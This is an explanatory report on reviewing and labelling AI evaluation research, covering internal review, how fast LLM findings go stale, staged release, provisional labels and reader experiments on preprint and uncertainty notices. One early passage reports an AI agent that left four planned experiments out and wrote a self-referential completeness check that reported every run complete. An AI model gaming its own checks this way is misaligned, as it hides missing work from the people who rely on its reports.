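EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) concludes that the study highlights the limits of checking final manuscripts. The inference is reasonable, but Lee, Kim and colleagues didn't test it, because they didn't compare reviewers who had only the papers with reviewers who had everything. Scientists read some of the papers to help validate the judge, but the researchers asked them about scientific goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs.

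The inference is strongest for the most common fault. Someone with only the draft can't tell a false claim of ten repetitions from a true one, however carefully they read. METR was in a similar position when it repeated Anthropic's miscount of its staff survey. Such a reader can still catch numbers that contradict each other, a weak baseline or a conclusion that goes beyond the results.

Even logs can mislead a reviewer who doesn't compare them with the original plan. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the launch program. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete and didn't detect the four missing ones.

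A reviewer with little time could pick ten numbers at random and ask the authors to show where each came from. In the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, roughly a quarter of the reported results lacked proper support. At that rate, ten random checks have a 94% chance of including at least one bad number. If only 5% are bad, the chance falls to 40%, so a clean result is much weaker evidence that the draft has no errors. People writing their own reports probably make fewer such mistakes than these agents did, but nobody has measured how many.

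### No direct test of internal review

No published study seems to compare an AI lab's error rate with and without internal review. The planted-error experiments measure how many errors journal reviewers notice, not how many the authors then fix. BenchGuard's tests concern benchmarks, and *Into the Unknown* concerns papers that no colleague had reviewed.

The evidence from medicine is also thin. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* says that little is known about how peer review affects the quality of published reports, despite an estimated annual cost of £1.9 billion. It describes one study in which reviewers of randomised trials missed more omissions than they found. Still, most of the changes they asked for improved the papers, for example by toning down the conclusions. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*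 bases its conclusion on a simulation.

Comparing labs that review heavily with labs that don't would not show how much review reduces errors, because labs probably give the most review to their most important and difficult work, which may contain more errors. Labs that look harder for mistakes also find and admit more of them. A fair test would randomly assign reports to have internal review or not, then have outsiders audit all of them. If review cut the share of reports with a serious error from 20% to 10%, the test would need about 200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few labs publish that many evaluation reports in a year.

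A lab could more easily repeat the BMJ experiment by planting errors in a copy of a draft and its code and seeing what its reviewers find. Two reviewers working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many errors a draft contains, without planted errors. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, there are about ten. Together the reviewers have found eight, so about two remain. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true number is higher.

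### How quickly findings go out of date

Review takes time, and findings about language models can go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

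By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. Most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any.

An expired finding wasn't necessarily wrong when it came out. Most of the 22 described failures that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters, while the findings that lasted were mostly about models' preferences and judgements. Widely cited findings may also be unusual. The study is good evidence that claims about what models can't do soon go out of date, but it doesn't measure how many findings contained errors that a reviewer could have caught.

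If a finding stays useful for 15 months, a two-week internal review uses up about 3% of that time, while six months in peer review uses up 40%. Reviewers spend very little of those six months reading. In the BMJ training trial, they spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A lab can avoid most of the wait by setting aside an afternoon for a colleague to do the review.

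*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about Queen and Zou's work, gives an example of the effect of long delays. A journal article from April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain exam questions, but the study had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner doesn't fault the study's design and notes that the article acknowledges the limitation. Turner therefore advises posting work publicly before peer review, or even skipping peer review when the results will be stale by the time the first comments arrive.

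Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Mark Finlayson as saying that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". But it also cites Julia Powles of UCLA, who argues that peer-reviewed studies are needed, partly because AI companies rely on academics for research they don't do themselves.

Waiting can also make a result harder to check. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five companies decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini repeated the test three times over 13 months. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, though the company still offered it under the same name. Companies gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring models. A reviewer who takes six months may no longer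 be able to rerun the experiment, and would then have to rely on saved transcripts.

### Fast release, and corrections that arrive late

The case for releasing early is strongest when the lab also releases the code and data. Readers get the result while it still applies to models they use, and outsiders can find errors that the lab missed, as Sakana's readers did in about a day.

The objection is that many people act on a result in its first few days, before anyone has had time to correct it. A company may choose a supplier, or another lab may copy the method. Some never see the correction. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles on medical trials and found that 24 had at least one published correction. Six of the 38 corrected errors were major, meaning they affected the study's conclusions. The corrections were sometimes hard to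 obtain, even for people looking for them. Open code also helps only if someone runs it, which is less likely for results that attract less attention than Sakana's.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has 100 reports ready and 20 contain a serious error. A two-week review that catches 30% of these errors would stop six faulty reports and add 200 weeks of delay across all 100, or about 33 weeks for each error stopped. If reviewers with access to the code and logs caught 60% in the same two weeks, the delay would fall to about 17 weeks per error, so what reviewers can see matters as well as how long they take. Whether that delay is justified depends on what readers would do with the faulty reports. It seems justified if a developer will use them to decide that a model needs no extra safeguards, but not if they describe a minor feature of a chatbot.

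A warning may need to go out before review is finished. If evaluators think they have found a way round a model's safeguards, they can tell the developer the same day and check the details before telling the public. This may take up some of the developer's time with a false alarm, but delaying a warning leaves users exposed.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release is a compromise between these positions. The team first sends the draft, code and transcripts to a few outside reviewers for about a week. It then publishes the code and a plain account of the results so that anyone can try to reproduce them. It holds back the press release, the leaderboard and any broad conclusion until someone outside the team has rerun the main result.

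OpenAI could have done something similar with its mathematics manuscripts by first releasing the results that had complete Lean proofs. That would have held back the one with the sign error, but mathematicians would have had to wait longer for the rest, including plenty of correct work.

Staging has drawbacks too. Early reviewers learn commercially useful information before everyone else, and the model's developer may use the time to press for softer wording. Readers can quote the first version as if it were final. Keeping some of a benchmark's tasks private protects the answers but prevents most outsiders from checking those tasks. The case for staging rests on reasoning about such tradeoffs, not on trials that compare it with releasing everything at once.

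Authors who release in stages should also decide when to rerun the test. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model. In that study, the models that replaced retired ones had the same bias, but its size and form were significantly different, so the old audit no longer showed how large the bias was.

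## How labs mark work as provisional

Organisations that release work before they finish checking it usually attach a warning. The warning may cover a whole website, a single post or one version of a tool, and readers often cannot tell from the wording what is unfinished.

### Notes, notebooks and status lines

METR publishes its main outputs under "Research" and the rest on a page called "Notes", which it describes as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". The Notes include an account of a two-hour game in which staff pretended to have AI systems with time horizons of about 200 hours, the study in which maintainers judged AI-written code changes, and METR's explanation of its curve-fitting mistake. The maintainer study deserves much more trust than the game, so the label alone is a poor guide to how reliable a Note is.

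Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, regularly publishes collections of small results. In the September 2025 issue, *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team expects to publish more about some of the ideas but will probably never write a paper about others. In its index, Anthropic also describes some work as a "preliminary note" or an "informal note", without explaining how they differ.

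Another Anthropic team runs the Alignment Science Blog for "early findings that we don't think warrant a full publication". But the blog also includes the company's pilot sabotage risk report, which METR reviewed and which received some of the most outside scrutiny of any AI company document from 2025.

OpenAI started a similar blog in December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", but also promises that the posts will be "rigorous research contributions". A short, careful experiment can fit both descriptions, but readers can't tell from them how much checking a given post has had.

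In the forum post *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, an OpenAI researcher explained that the company needed the blog because much of its safety research was too short or informal for its main blog and had no other outlet. A commenter, apparently from Google DeepMind, objected that a separate website mainly adds the company's branding to a post. The commenter saw this as a drawback for informal research because branding brings more readers to weak work as well as strong work. The commenter's colleagues mostly post such research directly to forums.

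On those forums, authors often begin with a line headed "epistemic status". The explainer *Epistemic status* quotes a definition that covers how confident the author is, how much reputation the author will stake on the post, and what tests the idea has passed. Someone can be very confident of an idea that nobody has tested, and forum users have argued about whether the line should give a degree of confidence or the reasons for it. A line that describes the work done is more useful to readers than one that says "somewhat confident". For example, Zuegel's *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* opens with a note that the first draft was dictated and then read through once for minor edits.

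### Beta versions and low version numbers

The usual labels for provisional software are "beta", "experimental" and a version number below 1.0. Under semantic versioning, a common numbering convention, anything may change before version 1.0, so a program that works with version 0.3 may fail with 0.4. "Experimental" often applies to a single feature that the developers may change or remove. "Beta" usually means that a product is complete enough to use but that its developers still expect to find problems. METR called its 2024 protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities a "beta", although the protocol was also its best guess at how developers should run such tests.

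Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, shows that a low version number is weak evidence of poor quality. AISI released it in May 2024 and was still numbering its releases 0.3 in late 2025, when outside organisations were already using it for serious work. The number gave them reason to record which release had produced a score and to retest their own code before upgrading, but no reason to think that Inspect calculated scores wrongly.

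The better of two versions can have a low version number. The repaired KernelBench, for example, is version 0.1. Version numbers can also rise quickly. Anthropic announced Petri, a tool for auditing models' behaviour, in October 2025 and Petri 2.0 in January 2026.

### Three things a label may mean

A provisional label may mean that fewer people have checked the work, that the result is uncertain even if the work was done properly, or that the product will change. If fewer people have checked the work, the reader should look for mistakes or wait for someone else to. If the result is uncertain, the reader should use the whole range instead of the central estimate. If the product may change, the reader should note the version and not assume that the result applies to the next one.

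Suppose a lab calls a score of 48% on 200 tasks "preliminary" because nobody has reviewed the grader. If the grader accepts 30% of failed attempts and rejects 5% of successes, a model that truly succeeds on 28% of the tasks would score 48%. But a reader might think "preliminary" means that more runs are coming, and allow only for sampling error. That gives a 95% range of roughly 41% to 55%, which doesn't include 28%, so the reader would plan for a model that can do about half of such tasks.

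A finding can remain uncertain even after careful checking. METR's time-horizon estimates, for example, have very wide error bars despite extensive checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs of each task, automatic and manual searches for reward hacking, and several people checking the flagged runs. This process typically takes at least a week or two. More review wouldn't narrow the error bars much, because the main problem is a shortage of long tasks.

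The common labels give readers only part of what they need:

| Label | Less checked? | Result uncertain? | May change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Notes | Suggested by "rough" | Suggested by "speculation" | Not stated |
| Circuits updates (Jermyn and Gurnee) | Yes | Yes | Papers will follow on some |
| OpenAI's alignment blog | Unclear, since it promises rigour | For ideas still being explored | Not stated |
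| Epistemic status | If the author says so | Usually | Rarely stated |
| Version below 1.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

### The label as an exemption

Authors also use these labels to release work that wouldn't meet their usual standard. Zuegel admits to first using status lines "as a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". Readers can benefit from seeing ideas that would otherwise go unpublished, and Zuegel still considers the practice honest. The practice is harder to defend when a company uses the label to excuse itself from a duty it owes to others.

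Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the model was experimental. Google wanted to release such models in a limited way, get feedback and improve them before the full launch. It planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Doshi added that Google had already tested the model for safety, including by having testers try to make it misbehave.

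Google said, in effect, that "experimental" meant the product might change, not that it had skipped the checks. Outsiders couldn't confirm this because the model card they would have consulted was missing. The release also wasn't very limited. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model, published benchmark scores to support this, and within days let anyone with a free account use it. If the model could have helped someone do serious harm, labeling it experimental would not have reduced that risk.

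Critics pointed to promises Google had made to governments. In 2023 it agreed with the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and in 2024 it signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Both commitments were voluntary, and companies could argue about when a release counted. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises.

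By then Google had published the card. A short version appeared in mid-April 2025, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one followed at the end of the month. Both came well before general availability in June, sooner than Doshi had said they would. But Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told TechCrunch that the first version contained very little and came weeks too late. Reed and colleagues later found that Google's report on this model met fewer of their criteria than OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports on theirs.

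Google has since shown that a company can keep a provisional label and still publish on time, by launching Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" with a model card in November 2025. It has also published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites that card on how Google's staff use AI.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new one. Giving outsiders access doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception depends on purpose, so calling a release "experimental" isn't enough. A company would struggle to argue that the exception covers a model offered free to the public.

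### Why British statisticians dropped "experimental"

The UK's official statisticians had a similar problem with the word "experimental". For years, government departments published new or changing figures as "experimental statistics". The label caused confusion because departments used it inconsistently and it could suggest that the figures were only a trial and not fit to use. In 2023 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which sets the standards for official figures, replaced it with "official statistics in development".

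The British label, unlike Google's in March 2025, doesn't exempt anyone from publishing information. Statistics in development still come under the regulator's code of practice, and the department has to explain what it is developing and why. The label should come off when that work is finished.

A department can also apply the label to an old series that has got worse. The Office for National Statistics applied it to the Labour Force Survey, the main source of British employment figures, after fewer people responded and the estimates became volatile. The Bank of England and others had relied on the survey for decades, so "experimental" would have been an odd description. AI evaluators now use provisional labels mostly for new work, but they could use a similar label for an established benchmark with newly discovered faults.

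The new name, "in development", is still somewhat ambiguous. Readers can tell from it that the method may change, but they have to read the accompanying notes to learn how wrong the current figure might be.

### Do caveats travel with a result?

METR's time-horizon chart is a good case for studying what happens to warnings as a result spreads, because so many people have repeated it. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes it spreading among forecasters and on social media, and reaching the Financial Times. METR published the chart as full research, so the warnings in this case are ordinary caveats, not a provisional label.

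The paper gave many caveats, including five ways in which its tasks were easier or tidier than real work. For example, a program could score every task, and few tasks penalized a single mistake. But the summary's proposed measure, "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", leaves out both the 50% success rate and the restriction to mostly software tasks.

News coverage has kept some of METR's qualifications and dropped others. A 2025 news article in Nature reported METR's forecast that AI would handle month-long tasks by about 2029. The passage included the 50% success rate but didn't mention that the forecast was about software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the original finding without either qualification. It also says the original chart showed task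 length doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was about seven. The four-month figure may come from more recent models, which have improved faster.

Even a writer trying to correct misunderstandings can repeat an outdated estimate. On March 17, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) cited METR's February announcement that an Anthropic model could complete tasks that take people more than 14 hours. METR had lowered the estimate to about 12 hours two weeks before the article appeared. Thompson's sentence also omits that the estimate is for a 50% success rate.

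Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 5, 2026) kept more of the caveats. Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours, said not to take it literally, and included the 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra works at METR, so this is weak evidence about how other readers treat the number.

METR has tried several ways to correct the misreadings, including a January 2026 Note by Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors. Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean someone can safely hand over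 every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

In February, METR gave the chart its own page, with answers to common questions. METR explains there that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs or work alone for eight hours, and that the 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different results. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

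By November, METR had put the warning that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure in the title of its next update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America used its headline to report a different limitation, that models lag at tasks requiring judgement. METR had found, for instance, that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A limitation that is itself a new finding may be more likely to be repeated than one about method, though a single headline can't establish that.

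### What critics and defenders say about the chart

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, blames METR as well as its readers. Witkin says METR is open about how unrealistic its tasks are, but calls its public wording misleading because it generalises about "humans" from a small group. METR measured each task's length by timing contractors, whom it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin estimates about three successful attempts per task. METR's own engineers, working on code they knew, were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors given the same jobs. Witkin also argues METR should have considered a different chart for its main result. On the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to real work, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time.

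One reader replied that the values on the vertical axis matter much less than the straight line. If every task really takes experts a fifth as long, every model's horizon falls by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform, because experts might save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make progress look faster than it was. Another reader thought the useful question was how far to update on the chart, since the right amount was clearly not zero.

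ErnestScribbler (2026) later partly settled this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, so sampling uncertainty in the human times matters less than Witkin expected. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, as Kwa also says.

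Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that comparing horizons can be misleading even when they are accurate. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian suggests reading the horizons alongside plots that reveal such irregularities, though people who see only the horizons would miss this warning.

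Some criticism of the chart is about how other people have used it. Naam compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from models' scores on a different index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Such extrapolations can go far beyond the 16 hours at which METR says its own measurements become unreliable. Readers who see only the extrapolation will not see a notice on METR's chart.

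METR accepts some responsibility and wishes its original blog post had been clearer about which tasks the chart covered. Clearer wording might have helped, but the chart's history can't show how much. People are more likely to write about misreadings than correct readings. METR added warnings over time, but the models, estimates and audience were also changing, and there was never a version without caveats for comparison. To isolate the effect of a label or warning, a researcher would have to show the same result, with and without it, to randomly assigned groups of readers.

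## Experiments on how readers respond to provisional labels

Researchers have tested how readers respond to the label "preprint", used for papers that scientists post online before peer review, and to warnings that an official statistic is uncertain. Like "rough notes", "preprint" mainly signals that fewer people have checked the work.

The results are easiest to compare as effect sizes. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. At 0.2, a random member of the group with the higher average gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ.

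### Preprints and journal articles

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, gave non-scientists short descriptions of five findings from psychology and behavioural economics, including one that poverty drains people's attention. They told some readers that the findings came from peer-reviewed journal articles and others that they came from preprints. Readers then rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 7.

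| Readers | What they learned about preprints | Journal article | Preprint | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 in Germany | Only the word "preprint" | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 466 in the US | Only the word "preprint" | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 |
| 113 students in Germany | A long explanation of peer review | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
| 727 in the US, in four groups | That preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
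| Same experiment | A short explanation from the authors | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| Same experiment | The same explanation, with no source given | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

The word alone made no clear difference. The gaps in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and further tests ruled out a gap of 0.5 or more in Germany and 0.3 or more in the US. Readers rated the work lower once they learned that it had not been peer reviewed. The explanations added little to this drop, since credibility ratings did not differ significantly among the three preprint groups in the last experiment. However, readers who got an explanation rated the quality control of the findings as less strict.

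In another experiment, 52 people read the long explanation and then rated preprints and journal articles in general, side by side. They gave journal articles 5.63 and preprints 4.00, a much wider gap than in the other experiments. This format encouraged them to compare the two, which someone reading a single report has no reason to do.

The US figures describe only people who noticed the label. In the second experiment, Wingen and colleagues recruited 753 people and asked them how the findings had been published. Only 476 answered correctly, even with a second chance to read the text. Some of the others may have been bots or people rushing through a paid survey, but ordinary readers skim too. In the last experiment, readers who got an explanation had to answer three extra questions correctly to stay in the study, so those groups may have been left with more careful readers.

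Scientists rarely give readers the information that made a difference. Wingen and colleagues checked 200 recent preprints in June 2020. The scientists had identified only 27.5% as preprints, stated in 15.5% that the work had not been peer reviewed, and never explained that peer review is a check on quality.

### News stories about unreviewed research

Most people learn about new research from news stories, where a label is one detail among many. For *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023) showed 415 American adults versions of a real news article in April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were becoming widely available. The article reported that people who had no side effects from a vaccine were probably still protected. Half of the readers saw a version that called the research a preprint and briefly explained the term. In a separate split,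 half saw a hedged version, in which claims contained words like "may" and "could" and the scientists admitted that they didn't know why people reacted differently.

The preprint notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including how certain readers thought the science was, how much they trusted the scientists and the article, and how willing they were to get vaccinated.

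The hedged version had small effects. Readers thought the evidence less certain (*d* = 0.26) and the scientists less competent and less trustworthy (*d* = 0.22 for both). Their intention to get vaccinated fell from 5.60 to 5.15 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.21). Yet the hedges concerned side effects, and every version included a scientist's assurance that having no side effects was no reason to worry about the vaccine's efficacy. Readers seem to have let caution about side effects influence a decision that rested mostly on other evidence.

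The effects also varied between readers. Hedging lowered trust and intentions only among people less interested in hearing about the limits of research, who made up 40% to 56% of the sample depending on the question. It improved attitudes to the vaccine among the 9% who most strongly believed that medical knowledge keeps changing.

Some of the same researchers tested a fuller notice in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 431 American adults and 837 students read an article about a study on mixing brands of booster vaccine. One version called the study a preprint "not yet evaluated by outside experts or published in a scientific journal".

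Both groups picked up on the notice, the students far more than the adults. It made the students, but not the adults, think the science was less certain, with an effect of about 0.3. It had no significant direct effect in either group on trust in the scientists or the article, attitudes to boosters, or willingness to get one. The groups were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 among the adults and 0.19 among the students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

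Wicke and colleagues also tested milder hedging, which used "may" and "could" without saying that anything was unknown. This hedging made the adults think the science was slightly less certain but did not affect their trust or intentions, so the harm found in the earlier experiment did not recur. The milder wording could explain this. Readers may also have cared less about boosters than about first vaccinations, or have already made up their minds by late 2021.

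A related experiment, *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, compared a brief preprint notice, a fuller one and no notice. It found that the notices had no overall effect on credibility. Among readers who remembered seeing a notice, both versions were associated with higher credibility, apparently because the openness impressed them. Among Republicans, seeing the science as uncertain was associated with lower credibility. Opposite reactions like these could cancel out in an average, though analyses based on what readers noticed are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

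The notices do so little partly because few people know the word "preprint". Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, asked 1,702 people, including those in the booster experiments, what it meant. Only 28% of students and 10% of other adults gave a definition that scholars would accept. Reading an article that defined the term helped the students but not the other adults. Outsiders may understand "research note" and "beta" no better.

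### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of telling readers that a number is uncertain. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Everyone given the unemployment text read that an official report put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. One group saw only this figure. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

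The range barely changed how much people trusted the number. Trust averaged 4.31, against 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, and the difference was not significant. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number to 3.51 (*d* = 0.75). It also slightly lowered trust in the report's writers (0.28), whereas the range did not.

Later experiments produced a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. Across all four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range lowered trust in the source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.21. Formatting may also matter. In one experiment, "±99,000" after an estimate lowered trust in the number, but the equivalent range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not. In the next experiment, neither format lowered trust in the number.

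Readers who saw the word "estimated" thought the number was just as certain as readers who didn't see it. An evaluator who writes that a model scored "an estimated 48%" probably won't make readers see the score as less certain.

The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (0.19) but didn't measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7. They might react differently to a company describing its own product.

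A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it reduced trust in the information more than giving a range did. Such admissions reduced trust in the source in only one of the two studies. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a general statement that there is "some uncertainty".

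The effect on readers also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 experiments by four types: known gaps in knowledge (deficient uncertainty), numerical error ranges or probabilities (technical), the tentativeness of research in general (scientific), and disagreement among experts (consensus). Most of the harmful effects came from experiments on disagreement, and none of those experiments found a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had only positive or null effects. A drop as small as the 0.15 in the unemployment and migration experiments is easy to miss in a single study, so some of the null results may include slight harm.

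*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covers 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting disagreement had a small negative effect (*d* = −0.12). This creates a tradeoff for organisations that publish their reviewers' objections. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, for example, give readers far more information than an error bar could, but disagreement is also the type of uncertainty most likely to reduce trust.

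It may help if researchers admit the limits of their own work. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist responsible for a study discussed its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy and no less expert. Ratcliff and colleagues note that similar benefits did not appear when an unaffiliated scientist raised the doubts, perhaps because readers took that as a dispute.

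### Belief, trust, action and sharing

A label might lower belief in a claim without lowering trust in the people who made it, and either could change without affecting what readers do. Many arguments about labels treat these outcomes as one. Studies also measure uncertainty inconsistently. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures in 58 studies. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, took unusual care to measure belief, credibility and intended behaviour separately in a sample of 2,247 people.

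The table sorts the main results by outcome. A minus sign means the label or warning lowered the rating. The first column mixes ratings of credibility, certainty and reliability, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Label or warning | Belief in the claim | Trust in the source | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Preprint" alone (Wingen and colleagues) | No clear effect | Not measured | Not measured |
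| "Not peer reviewed", US readers (Wingen and colleagues) | −0.21 to −0.33 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Preprint notice in a news story (Ratcliff and colleagues) | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fuller preprint notice (Wicke and colleagues) | −0.3 for students, no clear effect for adults | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Hedged news story (Ratcliff and colleagues) | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
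| Numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.15 | No clear effect | Not measured |
| Vague statement of uncertainty (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.55 | −0.21 | Not measured |

Readers' beliefs were the easiest to change. The second column shows that a plain notice or a range did no measurable damage, which is somewhat reassuring for organisations worried about their reputation.

The evidence on how labels affect people's actions is limited because it comes from what people said they would do about vaccines, and many already had firm views on that subject. An engineer choosing between two models has less at stake personally and might be easier to sway. The experiments in the table also didn't measure willingness to share a result, which matters because a label can't help people who receive the result without it. Readers may also share a claim they only half believe because it is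 interesting.

### Better judgement or just less belief

All five findings that Wingen and colleagues used had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so the "preprint" label was false. It lowered belief in findings that had passed peer review at two of the most selective journals. Readers reasonably used the information they had, but the experiment couldn't show that their beliefs moved closer to the truth. Peer-reviewed findings in psychology also often fail to replicate. The researchers averaged the five ratings, so the result doesn't show whether readers became more doubtful of the weaker findings than of the stronger ones.

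One way a label can improve readers' judgement is by separating groups of reports that differ in quality. Suppose 10% of reviewed reports and 30% of unreviewed ones contain a serious error, and readers who can't tell them apart give every report an 80% chance of being sound. An ideal label would raise their estimate to 90% for reviewed reports and lower it to 70% for unreviewed ones. If it instead lowered their estimate for unreviewed reports to 40%, they would be 30 points too pessimistic about those reports, whereas without the label they were only 10 points too optimistic.

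Nobody can say which of these a real label does, for two reasons. The experiments used rating scales, and a fall from 4.65 to 4.39 out of 7 doesn't translate into a probability. The error rate of unreviewed evaluation reports is also unknown. For COVID-19 preprints, Ratcliff and colleagues cite research that found conclusions rarely changed substantially before journal publication, so a large drop in belief would have been a mistake.

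A provisional label could also work by prompting readers to examine a report more closely. Readers can't use a notice that appears on every report to identify which ones are wrong, but it might lead them to check the grader or look for a weak baseline. None of these experiments gave readers the code or data they would have needed for those checks.

Some evidence suggests that readers respond more to the presence of a warning than to its content. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure for some readers, and told others that the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size of the uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain readers thought the figure was. They may not have known whether a range of 142,000 was wide for an unemployment figure. An evaluator can supply that context by saying,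 for example, that the range is too wide to tell two models apart.

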